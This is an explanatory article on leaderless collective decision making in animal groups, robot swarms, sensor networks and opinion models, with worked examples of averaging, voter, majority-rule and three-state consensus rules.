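# Collective decision making without central leadership: consensus, best-of-n choice and task allocation

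## What is a group decision without a leader?

Without any member giving orders, a honeybee swarm chooses one new nest site and an ant colony divides its workers among foraging, brood care and building. Collective decision making without central leadership is the study of how groups do this. Biologists and physicists study it in animals and mathematical models, and swarm robotics engineers write rules that let many simple robots make similar decisions. In this field, an agent is an insect, robot or program that senses, communicates and acts on its own. A swarm is a large group of simple agents that interact only with others nearby.

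*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017) defines a collective decision as a choice that, once the group has made it, nobody can attribute to any individual agent. The definition works better if it means that no single member's choice settled the outcome. Taken literally, it is too strict, because a researcher who simulates a swarm can log every message and identify the one that tipped the majority. A herd that walks wherever its dominant animal walks also ends up in one place, but this is not a collective decision because one animal chose the place.

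A definition must also specify when a decision has been made. For a swarm of N robots, Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo require a large majority M to favour the same option, with M ≥ (1 − δ)N. The designer sets δ well below one half. With 100 robots and δ = 0.1, the swarm has decided once 90 of them favour one option. Consensus is the case δ = 0, in which every robot must agree. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole* (Valentini, 2019) explains the need for a large majority with the example of a migrating swarm, which may lose members if too many still favour other sites when the majority leaves.

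### Agreement and task allocation

Some collective decisions end with everyone choosing the same thing, and others end with members choosing different things for the benefit of the group. In *Swarm robotics*, a review that classifies the field's work by method and by the behaviour studied, Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues (2013) call the first kind consensus achievement (agreement) and the second task allocation.

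The goal of agreement is uniformity, which is usually a failure in task allocation. For example, if every worker in an ant colony forages, none is left to tend the brood. A rule that makes agents imitate one another can therefore help a group agree but ruin its division of labour.

Agreement problems can be further divided into discrete and continuous ones. In a discrete problem the options are separate and countable, such as the paths through a maze, and picking the best of them is the best-of-n problem. In a continuous problem the options form a range, such as all the directions in which a flock could fly. A range allows compromise. Agents that prefer headings of 10 and 20 degrees can settle on 15, but the midpoint between two nest sites may be an open field with nowhere to nest.

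The categories overlap because they sort the questions one can ask about a behaviour, and one behaviour can raise several. For example, an encyclopedia article by Dorigo, Birattari and Brambilla follows the 2013 classification and puts collective motion under navigation, while Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo treat it as continuous agreement. Both texts cite the same flocking experiments with robots.

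### What the absence of a leader rules out

In a leaderless group, no member has the fixed job of coordinating the others or sees the whole situation. Under the strict requirement in the IRIDIA article, a swarm does not rely on a central controller, leaders, or any robot with a predefined role.

People outside a leaderless group can still arrange a great deal for it. In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016), a hundred robots chose between two sites without central planning or global communication. A Kilobot is a low-cost robot 3.3 centimetres wide that moves on vibrating motors and exchanges infrared messages over about 20 centimetres. The experimenters wrote the rule that every robot followed, made one site twice as good as the other, set up a lamp as a landmark, and placed five extra robots at the edge of each site to broadcast its quality. The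 robots compared the sites without a central device, by advertising a better site for longer so that others heard about it more often. A group can follow a designer's rules and share a common goal without having a leader, but not if a device collects all the reports and announces the winner.

Members may also differ in what they know. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, built a model in which a few informed animals steer a moving group although the others cannot tell who is informed. At each time step an animal applies these rules:

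1. If any other animal is closer than a minimum distance, turn away from it. This takes priority over everything else.
2. Otherwise, add up the directions towards all neighbours within a larger radius and the directions in which those neighbours are heading. Scale the sum to length 1 and call it d.
3. An uninformed animal turns towards d. An informed animal also has a preferred direction g, such as the way to food, and turns towards (d + ωg) / |d + ωg|.

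The weight ω sets how strongly an informed animal favours its preferred direction, g. At ω = 0 it behaves like the uninformed animals, near 1 it balances its preference against its neighbours, and above 1 the preference dominates. The model adds a little random error to every turn. The animals do not signal to or recognise one another. An informed animal drifts a little towards g, its neighbours follow it as they would any neighbour, and other animals follow those neighbours in turn. In the simulations, informed animals tended to end up at the front.

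Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members to guide them with a given accuracy. In groups of 50 with 5 informed members, greater stubbornness (a higher ω) made the group more accurate but also more likely to split.

Couzin and colleagues then gave informed members conflicting preferences. In groups of 100 where five animals preferred one direction and five preferred another, the group travelled in the average direction when the two were close together and picked one at random when they were far apart. If six animals preferred one direction and five the other, and the directions differed enough, the group went with the six, although no animal knew whether it was in the majority. When the researchers let informed animals strengthen their preference while the group was moving roughly their way and weaken it otherwise, groups made a clear choice even when the directions were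 closer together.

The paper's title uses the word "leadership", and in one sense the informed animals do lead. But they have no formal position, and the role passes to whichever animals have the information. The group is still leaderless in the sense above, although this description fits less well as the number of informed members approaches one.

These results all come from simulations, but *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes an experiment in which the same mechanism appeared in people. Participants steered avatars in a computer game and could communicate only through movement. A minority earned a larger reward for reaching a particular target, and it could lead the others there, most effectively when its members set off early and in similar directions. In *On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots*, Firat, Ferrante and colleagues (2019) applied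 the idea to simulated robots that gather at one of two resting sites. A robot that reached a site stopped there with a probability of 0.03 if it saw no other robot resting and about 0.47 if it saw one. Programming fewer than 20 per cent of the robots never to stop at the wrong site was enough for the swarm to gather consistently at the right one.

Uninformed members, who have no preference, may also affect a group's choice. Couzin and co-workers later tested in schooling fish whether a determined minority can dictate that choice, and whether uninformed members return control to the numerical majority. *Decision making in heterogeneous self-propelled particle systems* (2025) models that hypothesis by coupling opinions to movement.

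### Neighbours, rounds and the mean-field model

Most models in the field use the same few parts. Each agent holds an opinion, which is the option or value it currently favours, and has neighbours, which are the agents whose opinions it can perceive. Links between neighbours form a network, which changes all the time in a moving swarm. Many models also divide time into rounds, in which every agent looks at its neighbours once and updates its opinion once. In real swarms each robot updates when it is ready, but rounds make the arithmetic easier.

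Following every agent in a large network soon becomes unmanageable. The mean-field model avoids this by tracking only the share of the group that holds each opinion. It assumes that the group is very large and well mixed, so the chance of meeting an agent with a given opinion equals that opinion's share of the group.

Suppose 60 per cent of a group favours option a and 40 per cent favours b. In each round, every agent looks at two others at random and adopts the majority opinion among the three. An agent with opinion a switches only if both others favour b, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An agent with opinion b switches with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. After one round, the share of a is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.648. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 for the next four rounds, so a modest lead grows to near-unanimity in five rounds.

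Now suppose that ten agents stand in a row, with the six that favour a on the left and the four that favour b on the right, and that each agent sees only the agents directly beside it. The rule and the shares are the same as before. The last a sees one a and one b, which with its own opinion makes two to one for a, so it does not change. The first b keeps its opinion for the same reason, and the other agents see no disagreement. The row stays at six to four for ever. Valentini and colleagues warn of this kind of deadlock in robot swarms, where robots with the same opinion can cluster in space. They had their Kilobots wander about the nest while advertising to keep the opinions mixed.

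### Equations, simulations and physical experiments

Researchers test a rule with equations, simulations, or experiments on real animals or machines. The Kilobot study is useful because it applied all three methods to the same problem.

Valentini and colleagues first wrote four mean-field equations for the shares of robots exploring or advertising each site, and used the equations to prove that, whatever the sites' qualities, full agreement on either site is stable and a balanced split between them is not. Experiments alone could not establish this for every case, but the proof assumes an infinite, well-mixed group with perfect measurements. The equations gave curves of the same shape as the robots' but ran about three times faster. The robots also started 8.4 minutes late on average because they had to visit a site before they had anything to report. The researchers suspected that the robots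 were slower because they got in each other's way. They found the factor of three by hand, so the equations predicted the swarm's final state much better than the time it took to get there.

A simulation can model a finite group, in which chance matters. The same team simulated 100 agents, one event at a time, 1,000 times. The results reproduced the robots' average course and also the variation between runs, which the equations cannot predict. In the equations, a perfectly balanced group stays stuck, but a finite group always tips one way or the other. A simulation includes only what its programmers put in, though, and this one left out the robots' bodies and collisions. It also took the factor of three from the earlier comparison.

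The physical experiment included hardware failures and steering problems, which both models had left out. An average of 0.7 robots per run failed through flat batteries, stuck motors or short circuits after collisions, and some others steered too badly to reach the sites. In 20 runs of 90 minutes each, a broad majority always favoured the better site, but the swarm almost never reached full agreement. Because real robots are slow and costly to run, the experiment covered only one arena, one pair of qualities and two settings of the rule, with ten runs for each setting.

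When a mean-field model and a simulation disagree, the cause may be the model's parameter values, which often come from a different system. Firat and colleagues simulated their gathering robots and also described them with equations. With parameter values taken from earlier work on cockroaches, the equations needed about 80 per cent informed members to reproduce what the simulated swarm did with fewer than 20 per cent. With other values, the two agreed.

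### The usual claims for leaderless groups

Engineers want leaderless swarms for two main reasons. A swarm with no central controller has no single point of failure, and losing a few members should do little harm. It should also grow easily, because an agent that deals only with those nearby has about as many neighbours in a swarm of a thousand as in a swarm of fifty. According to the IRIDIA article, this holds only if adding robots does not greatly change how densely they are packed.

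Both claims need testing, and the results so far are mixed. The Kilobots reached the right decision in every run despite their breakdowns. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) induced failures in a swarm whose task depended on cooperation, and combined the trials with a reliability model. The worst case was robots that failed only in part, which are often harder for a swarm to tolerate than robots that stop completely. With such robots present, the system's reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew, because more members meant more chances of a harmful fault.

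Firat and colleagues enlarged their arena fivefold when they went from 20 robots to 100, which kept the density constant. In a fixed space, adding robots past a critical density can lower the performance of the whole swarm. In the simulations of *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), a robot that meets another turns on the spot to avoid it and collects no new samples of its environment while it turns. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge* (2023) describes simulations of a warehouse and two smaller scenarios, in which a system near its critical size either worked well or was almost completely jammed, with hardly anything in between. Swarms can also have faulty or contrary members, and *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) lists robustness against them as a problem that researchers have not sufficiently addressed.

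### Three small problems

Three small problems illustrate much of the subject. In one, a few thermometers show different readings, and each can exchange data with only one or two of the others. They must all reach the same figure, preferably the average of all the readings, though none of them has information about how many thermometers there are.

In another group decision, a swarm of 100 Kilobot robots has to choose the better of two sites. Fifty robots initially favour each site, and each robot visits one site at a time. The swarm has to converge on the better site before the robots' batteries run down.

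In the last case, two robots face two tasks. If both go to the nearer task, the farther one stays undone, and if each leaves the nearer task to its partner, neither robot does it. Copying makes matters worse here because the robots need to do different tasks.

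## How can agents agree on a number by talking only to their neighbours?

Thermometers with different readings can reach the same value if each repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this procedure in 1974 as a model of how a panel of experts might merge their estimates. It reappeared about two decades later in work on combining sensor readings.

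DeGroot's rule is x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) lists the agents' values in round t and W is a table of weights with one row and one column for each agent. Row i holds the weights agent i gives to every agent, including itself. No weight is negative and each row adds up to 1, so every new value is a weighted average of old ones. An agent gives weight 0 to anyone who is not its neighbour, and it needs only its own row.

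### Three thermometers in a line

Suppose three thermometers in a line show 0, 3 and 12 degrees, and each exchanges data only with its neighbours. The mean of their readings is 5 degrees.

The simplest weighting is a plain average, in which each thermometer gives its own value and each neighbour's value equal weight. After one round the left thermometer holds (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, the middle one (0 + 3 + 12)/3 = 5, and the right one (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5. The middle column of the table below shows what happens next.

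| Round | Plain average | Metropolis weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 12 | 0, 3, 12 |
| 1 | 1.5, 5, 7.5 | 1, 5, 9 |
| 2 | 3.25, 4.67, 6.25 | 2.33, 5, 7.67 |
| 3 | 3.96, 4.72, 5.46 | 3.22, 5, 6.78 |
| 4 | 4.34, 4.71, 5.09 | 3.81, 5, 6.19 |
| Limit | 4.71 | 5 |

With plain averaging the thermometers agree on 33/7, or about 4.71, instead of the true mean of 5. The sum of the three values falls from 15 to 14 in the first round, so the mean changes. A weighted sum stays constant, with the left, middle and right values weighted 2, 3 and 2. It is 2×0 + 3×3 + 2×12 = 33 at the start and 3 + 15 + 15 = 33 after one round. Once all three hold the same value c, 7c must equal 33. The middle thermometer has more weight because it averages three values and the others average two, so its low reading of 3 pulls the result below the true mean.

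In *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2006) proved that a different choice of weights always preserves the mean. Each link gets a weight of 1/(1 + m), where m is the larger of the neighbour counts at its two ends, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own value. In the line, the middle thermometer has two neighbours, so both links get a weight of one third. The outer thermometers keep two thirds of their own value and the middle one keeps one third. Both ends of a link use the same weight, so one end gains exactly what the other loses, and the sum stays at 15.

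To work out these weights, an agent needs to know only how many neighbours each of its neighbours has, not the size of the group. In this example, Metropolis weights are slower than plain averaging. They shrink the gap between the outer thermometers' values by a third each round, while plain averaging halves it, and they need 16 rounds to bring every value within 0.01 of 5. Plain averaging is good enough when any common value will do, for example when robots only need to head the same way.

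### When agreement is certain

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give the condition for agreement when weights are fixed. A group approaches agreement from every starting position if and only if, after enough rounds, any two agents both give weight, directly or through others, to some common agent. The line of thermometers meets this condition. Two pairs of agents that never exchange values with each other do not meet it, and each pair settles on its own number. If two agents start at 0 and 10 and each adopts the other's value outright, they swap values forever and never agree. In a connected network with two-way links, agents avoid this by keeping some weight on their own value.

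Weights can also change over time. Hegselmann and Krause consider one agent whose value never changes and a second that gives it less and less weight. If that weight is 1/t in round t, the second agent still converges to the first agent's value. If the weight is 1/t², starting from round 2, the second agent gets only halfway there because the weight shrinks too fast.

Links that come and go do less harm. Xiao and colleagues proved that Metropolis weights still lead to the exact mean if the links that keep recurring would connect the whole group if all were present at once. The network may be disconnected at any given moment, and many links may fail permanently.

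When links are one-way, the group still agrees if every agent can reach every other by following them, but it is sure to reach the true mean only if each agent gives out as much weight as it receives. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) points out that an agent that never changes its value draws all the others to that value. Two such agents with different values make agreement impossible, which is why some systems filter out suspect values.

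### What sets the speed

Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, studied averaging in continuous time rather than in rounds. In their equation, dx/dt = −Lx, each agent's value changes at a rate equal to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' values and its own. The table L is the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D holds each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal and A has a 1 wherever two agents share a link. For the three thermometers, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

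At the start, the left thermometer's value rises at a rate of 3, the middle one's rises at 9 − 3 = 6, and the right one's falls at 9. These rates sum to zero, so the mean stays at 5. In any connected network with two-way links, every agent approaches the true mean. A computer has to calculate these changes in steps, and one round with Metropolis weights on this line equals one step of length 1/3. The agents are guaranteed to agree if the step is shorter than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

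How long agreement takes depends on the network. The thermometers' distances from the mean are −5, −2 and 7. One can split these into two patterns, 6 × (−1, 0, 1) and 1 × (1, −2, 1), each of which keeps its shape as it shrinks. The equation gives

x(t) = 5 + 6e^(−t) (−1, 0, 1) + e^(−3t) (1, −2, 1).

The second pattern soon vanishes, so the time to agreement depends on the first, which decays at rate 1. These rates are eigenvalues of L. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and corresponds to the state in which everyone agrees. The second smallest, called the network's algebraic connectivity, is the decay rate of the slowest pattern and therefore sets the speed of agreement.

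In a line of agents, the slowest pattern to even out is a gentle slope from one end to the other. The values at the two ends may differ a lot, but neighbours' values differ only a little, so they change slowly. Linking the two outer thermometers would raise the algebraic connectivity from 1 to 3. A row of ten agents has an algebraic connectivity of about 0.10, and joining its ends to make a ring raises this to 0.38. For a long row of n agents, the algebraic connectivity is roughly 10/n². Doubling the length therefore makes agreement take about four times as long, which qualifies the claim that leaderless groups grow easily.

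Long-distance links speed up agreement. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that in a network of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, rewiring links at random can raise the algebraic connectivity to more than 1,500 times that of a regular network, where agents talk only to their nearest neighbours. Computers on a network can make such links, but robots limited to short-range infrared cannot.

### Sensors, formations and clocks

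Engineers use repeated averaging for sensor fusion, the combining of measurements from several sensors. If n sensors measure the same quantity with independent random errors of variance σ², the mean of their readings has an error variance of σ²/n. In *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus*, Xiao and colleagues show how every sensor can obtain this mean without sending anything to a fusion centre. A centre needs routes from every sensor, and these are hard to maintain when sensors move or links fail.

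The plain mean is not the best estimate if some sensors are more precise than others. In the simplest case, the sensors then run two averages side by side, one of each sensor's reading divided by its error variance and one of 1 divided by that variance. Dividing the first average by the second gives the best estimate. Sensors can also use their intermediate values before they fully agree.

In formation control, vehicles have to keep set distances from one another. Suppose three robots should stand in a row two metres apart. Each subtracts its offset in the row (0, 2 or 4 metres) from its position, and the robots then average the results. When the results are equal, the formation has the right shape, although nobody chose its location in advance. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that this method is the ordinary averaging equation with a constant added to each agent's rate of change, and that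 the constants do not affect its stability.

Clocks in a data centre drift apart because their crystals are imperfect, and they are traditionally synchronised by passing the time down a hierarchy from a reference clock. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) describes a system from Google in which each machine's network card instead compares its time with a randomly selected set of other cards and adjusts its clock. The accuracy holds as the data centre grows, provided the number of peers per card grows with the logarithm of the number of cards.

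Real networks add errors that the basic equation leaves out. Messages wait in queues, and they may take longer in one direction than in the other. Firefly discards measurements that a queue has probably delayed and favours paths with similar delays in both directions. On Google's latest network equipment, the cards stay within 10 nanoseconds of one another. However, averaging does not give a tight bound on the worst possible error. Clocks can also agree with one another and all be wrong, so a separate process synchronises the group to Coordinated Universal Time.

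### When averaging stops short of agreement

DeGroot's rule leads any sufficiently connected group to complete agreement, but groups of people often stay divided. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked what assumptions would make a mathematical model produce lasting divisions. One answer is that people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to their own.

In Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model, each agent replaces its opinion with the unweighted average of all opinions, including its own, that lie within a distance ε of it. Every agent can perceive every other, so their opinions determine who influences whom. The weights agents give one another therefore change as their opinions change, and the methods that solve DeGroot's model no longer apply.

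Six agents with opinions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and ε = 1 end up split into two groups. In the first round only the two end agents move, to 0.5 and 4.5, because each of the others has one opinion on either side at the same distance. The end agents keep moving inwards over the next rounds. By the fifth round the third agent has both the first and second within reach, but only the fourth on its other side, so it moves down to 1.89 while the fourth moves up to 3.11. These two are now more than 1 apart, and the groups settle at 1.67 and 3.33. Without the agent at 5, the remaining five agree on 2 in six rounds.

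Such a split is permanent. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 agents with random opinions between 0 and 1. In single runs from the same starting opinions, a bound of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, a bound of 0.15 left two camps and a bound of 0.25 produced consensus. Fifty runs at each of 40 bounds, with new starting opinions each time, showed the same progression. When agents were more tolerant in one direction than in the other, the consensus moved in that direction.

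*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, also describes a version by Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues in which agents meet in pairs and move their opinions closer together only if these differ by no more than the bound. Here too, a large bound leads to consensus and a small one leaves separate clusters of opinion.

Agents may also stop short of agreement because they stay attached to their first view. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, assumed that whatever shaped a person's initial opinion continues to act on it during the discussion. Hegselmann and Krause write the rule for agent i as

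xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) × (weighted average of the opinions at time t).

The number gᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures agent i's attachment to its first opinion. If it is 0 for everyone, the rule is DeGroot's. Suppose the three thermometers were people with their readings of 0, 3 and 12 as first opinions, using Metropolis weights and an attachment of one half. Their opinions would move closer together, to 1, 4 and 10, after which further discussion would change nothing. If attachments are positive and the members influence one another enough, full agreement is possible only if all the attached members agreed from the start.

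Friedkin and Johnsen used the model to argue against a division in sociology between theories of conformity and theories of conflict, because the same process of influence can produce either conformity or lasting disagreement. When everyone else in a group holds the same opinion, the model predicts that a dissenter will move towards it. When the others disagree among themselves, the outcome depends on who influences whom, and lasting differences are normal.

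The theory is much more developed than the evidence from people. In 1990 Friedkin and Johnsen knew of no research programme that had tested the model's implications. Researchers have used the model to estimate from experiments how open people are to one another's influence, but these estimates assume the model is correct.

Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) studied bounded confidence in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*. They examined replies about US politics on Reddit, replies about COVID-19 on Twitter, and follower links among Twitter users on contentious topics such as abortion and gun control. They scored users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts or from fact-checks of the pages they linked to. For each user, they compared the range of opinions among the people that user replied to or followed with the range in networks whose links they had shuffled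 at random.

The real ranges were narrower. In the two sets of replies the difference was moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations, and like-minded users clustered most strongly among followers. Many users' ranges also extended further to one side of their own opinion than to the other, usually towards the locally mainstream position. This fits the idea that people mostly engage with views near their own. But anyone with contacts has such a range, so a narrow one does not prove that influence stops at a sharp limit. Records of who replied to whom also do not show whether anybody changed their mind, since similar people may have sought each other out.

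## How do copying rules bring a group to a single choice?

Agents can't average separate options, such as driving on the left or on the right, but they can still agree by copying one another. The simplest copying rules treat all options as equally good, so the only goal is for everyone to choose the same one.

### The voter model

In the voter model an agent adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour. Clifford and Sudbury introduced it in 1973, and Holley and Liggett studied it under its present name in 1975. *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) notes that the original version had nothing to do with elections and described two species competing for space. A review by Redner (2018), *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, gives the steps:

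1. Pick one agent at random.
2. That agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. Repeat until everyone agrees.

A finite, connected group always reaches agreement by copying, even though its agents do not compare the options or count supporters. From any starting point, some possible sequence of copying leads to agreement, and once everyone agrees, there is no other opinion left to copy.

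Suppose 60 agents in a well-mixed group of 100 favour A and 40 favour B. A gains a supporter if step 1 picks a B supporter (probability 40/100) and that agent copies an A supporter (60/99). A loses a supporter if step 1 picks an A supporter (60/100) and that agent copies a B supporter (40/99). The two probabilities are equal, as they would be for any other split of the group. A's support is therefore always as likely to rise as to fall, and its average over many runs stays at 60. But every run ends with either 100 supporters of A or none, so the average can be 60 only if A wins in 60 per cent of runs.

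In general, an opinion's chance of winning equals its starting share. An opinion held by one agent in a hundred takes over the whole group 1 per cent of the time, and a 60 per cent majority loses 40 per cent of the time.

Agreement is also slow. If time is measured so that each agent updates once per unit on average, and ρ is A's starting share in a group of N, Redner gives the average time to agreement as

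T = −N[ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)].

From an even split, the group takes about 0.69N units of time on average to reach a single choice, or 69 units for 100 agents and 693 for 1,000. Starting at 60 to 40 shortens this only slightly, to 67 units for 100 agents. The time grows in proportion to N because the number of A supporters follows a random walk, which needs roughly N² steps to cover a distance of N, and each unit of time contains N steps.

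### How the network changes the result

If every agent has the same number of neighbours, an opinion's chance of winning still equals its starting share. Otherwise, agents with many neighbours have more influence because more agents can copy them. Suppose that in the line of three thermometers from the previous section, the middle agent favours A and the two outer ones favour B. The outer agents can copy only the middle one, and A wins half the time despite starting with only a third of the group. Redner shows that a single dissenter at the centre has an even chance of converting everyone, however many outer agents there are.

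In most networks, an opinion's chance of winning in the voter model is its supporters' share of the group, with each agent weighted by its number of neighbours. Plain averaging gave the middle thermometer extra weight for a similar reason. The two processes are closely related because, if A counts as 1 and B as 0, each agent's expected opinion in the voter model moves towards the average of its neighbours' expected opinions.

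The outcome also depends on which of the two agents changes its opinion. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, compared the voter model with a process in which the chosen agent imposes its opinion on a random neighbour instead of copying it. In the voter model, the chance that one agent's new opinion takes over the group is proportional to that agent's number of neighbours, k. In the reverse process it is proportional to 1/k, because others overwrite a well-connected agent's opinion more often. Programming robots to overwrite their neighbours' opinions instead of copying them therefore makes the best-connected robots the least influential instead of the most.

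The network also affects how long agreement takes. The time grows as N² in a row of agents, as N ln N on a two-dimensional grid, and as N on grids with three or more dimensions. For networks with varied numbers of neighbours, Sood and colleagues found that the time grows as Nμ₁²/μ₂, where μ₁ is the average number of neighbours and μ₂ the average of its square. Hubs therefore speed up agreement. If half the agents have 2 neighbours and half have 18, then μ₁ = 10 and μ₂ = 164, and agreement takes about 61 per cent as long as when everyone has 10. Having very few neighbours slows agreement. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) cites a result for random networks in which every agent has d neighbours. The time there includes a factor of (d − 1)/(d − 2), which is 2 for three neighbours and about 1.1 for ten.

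### Majority rule

A group keeps its initial majority much more reliably if each agent consults more than one other. The physicist Serge Galam studied models in which a population splits into small groups and each group adopts its majority opinion. If 60 per cent favour A and the groups are random sets of three, A's share rises to 64.8 per cent after one round, the same as in the earlier example where each agent looked at two others.

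If a share p of the population favours option A, a random group of three contains three As with probability p³ and two As with probability 3p²(1 − p). Under majority rule, the expected share after the next step is the sum, 3p² − 2p³, so the expected change is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the larger camp tends to grow at every step, whereas in the voter model the expected change is always zero.

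*Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2003) solves a version in which three random agents at a time adopt the majority opinion among them and return to the group. If n of N agents start with A, the paper's formula for A's chance of winning can be restated as the probability that N − 3 fair coins show at most n − 2 heads. With 60 supporters out of 100, A wins about 98 per cent of the time. With 600 out of 1,000, B's chance of winning is about one in ten billion. The outcome is uncertain only when the initial split is close. With 516 out of 1,000, for example, A wins about 84 per cent of the time.

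Large groups take about ln N time units to agree from a clear majority and 2 ln N from an even split, again with each agent updating once per unit on average. For 1,000 agents, that is roughly 7 and 14 units, compared with 693 in the voter model. Near the end, almost any group of three that contains a B also contains two As, so almost every B that gets picked switches. The number of Bs falls by a factor of about 2.7 per unit, so going from around N to one takes about ln N units. From an even split, chance must first produce a small lead of about √N agents. This lead then grows by a constant factor per unit, which takes another ln N units.

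These results assume a well-mixed group. In the row of ten agents described earlier, where each agent looked only at the two beside it, the split stayed at six to four forever. In Krapivsky and Redner's version, all three members of a group change together, so the boundary between the two opinions can move. It is equally likely to move either way, so a row always reaches agreement eventually, but the time grows as N² and the minority sometimes wins. In their simulations on two-dimensional grids, one opinion usually took over quickly. In the remaining runs, the two opinions formed nearly straight stripes that lasted a long time before one disappeared.

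### Adding an undecided state

Majority rule requires an agent to compare several opinions at once. Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat (2008), in *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority*, obtained a similar result from meetings between two agents at a time, by adding a third state in which an agent has no opinion. They call this state blank. In every meeting one randomly chosen agent is the initiator and another is the responder, and only the responder can change:

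- If the two have opposite opinions, the responder becomes blank.
- If the responder is blank and the initiator has an opinion, the responder adopts it.
- In all other cases nothing happens.

The majority extends its lead by recruiting undecided agents, who are more likely to copy one of its members. With 50 agents for A, 30 for B and 20 undecided, an undecided agent that adopts an opinion adopts A five times out of eight. Meetings between agents with opposing opinions make supporters of A and B undecided at the same average rate, so these meetings don't widen the lead. Honeybees use a similar step, called cross-inhibition, when they choose a nest.

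Angluin and colleagues proved that n agents very probably agree within order n log n meetings, or order log n per agent. In their simulations from an even split, each agent initiated about 3 ln n meetings, or about 35 in a group of 100,000. The constant in their proof is in the thousands, which they call a gross overestimate.

The initial majority very probably wins if its lead grows faster than √n log n. The proof compares the lead with the running total of a series of fair coin tosses. Over n log n meetings, that total very probably stays within about √n log n of its starting point, and the real lead does at least as well because the blanks favour the majority. For a million agents, √n log n is about 14,000, or 1.4 per cent of the group, although the theorem concerns rates of growth and sets no exact threshold. *An Almost Tight Lower Bound for Plurality Consensus with Undecided State Dynamics*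 (2025) reports that later work usually requires a lead of order √(n log n), which is about 3,700 for a million agents.

With a smaller lead, the wrong side can win. A rule that always identifies the majority needs at least four states, according to *Time-space trade-offs in population protocols for the majority problem*, and such rules are generally slow if the number of states is fixed. The three-state rule is fast because it allows some risk of error.

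Angluin and colleagues also extended the rule to more than two options. They write each option as a string of binary digits, and the group settles the digits one at a time. With k digits, this takes on the order of kn log n meetings. The group always chooses an option that somebody originally favoured, but Angluin and colleagues left open whether it tends to be the most popular one.

Redner describes a related way to preserve a majority with pairwise meetings. Each agent is either confident or unsure of its opinion. When it meets an agent with a contrary opinion, it becomes unsure if it was confident and switches if it was already unsure. In a well-mixed group of N agents, even a slight initial imbalance leads to agreement in a time of order ln N.

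Cells may use something like the three-state rule when they switch from preparing to divide (the G2 phase) to dividing (the M phase), a switch that has to be complete. An enzyme called Cdk drives it. Active Cdk activates its own activator and inhibits its own inhibitor, so Cdk and its inhibitor each reinforce themselves, as the two opinions do in the three-state rule. *Efficient Switches in Biology and Computer Science* (Cardelli, Hernansaiz-Ballesteros and colleagues, 2017) compared the equations of the two systems. The classical model of the cell switch behaved similarly to the three-state rule but switched more slowly and never completely. Adding reactions that involve an enzyme called Greatwall made the model's average behaviour match that of the three-state rule exactly. Experiments with frog and starfish eggs have confirmed that Greatwall is essential for a complete switch.

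The match is between two sets of equations, with every reaction rate set to the same value. It shows that the cell's network could work as a fast majority vote among molecules. Cardelli and colleagues point out that biologists have studied the speed of such switches much less than their stable states, and that it is unclear how far evolution has optimised the switches for speed.

### The naming game

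Sometimes a group has to invent its options before it can choose one. Robots exploring an unknown place, for example, may need a word for an object that nobody has named. The computer scientist Luc Steels proposed the naming game for such problems in 1995. In a simplified version by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, all agents start with an empty list of words for one object. In each game, a randomly chosen speaker and hearer do the following:

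1. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer has the word on its list, both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, it adds it to its list.

Almost all early games fail, so the lists grow. The population soon has about N/2 different words. If each agent knows k of them, a hearer recognises the speaker's word with a probability of about 2k/N. A failure adds one word and a success deletes about 2k. Additions and deletions balance when 4k²/N is about 1, which gives lists of about √N/2 words, or about 16 words each in a group of 1,000. This estimate is rough, but simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues confirm that the total number of words at the peak grows as N^1.5.

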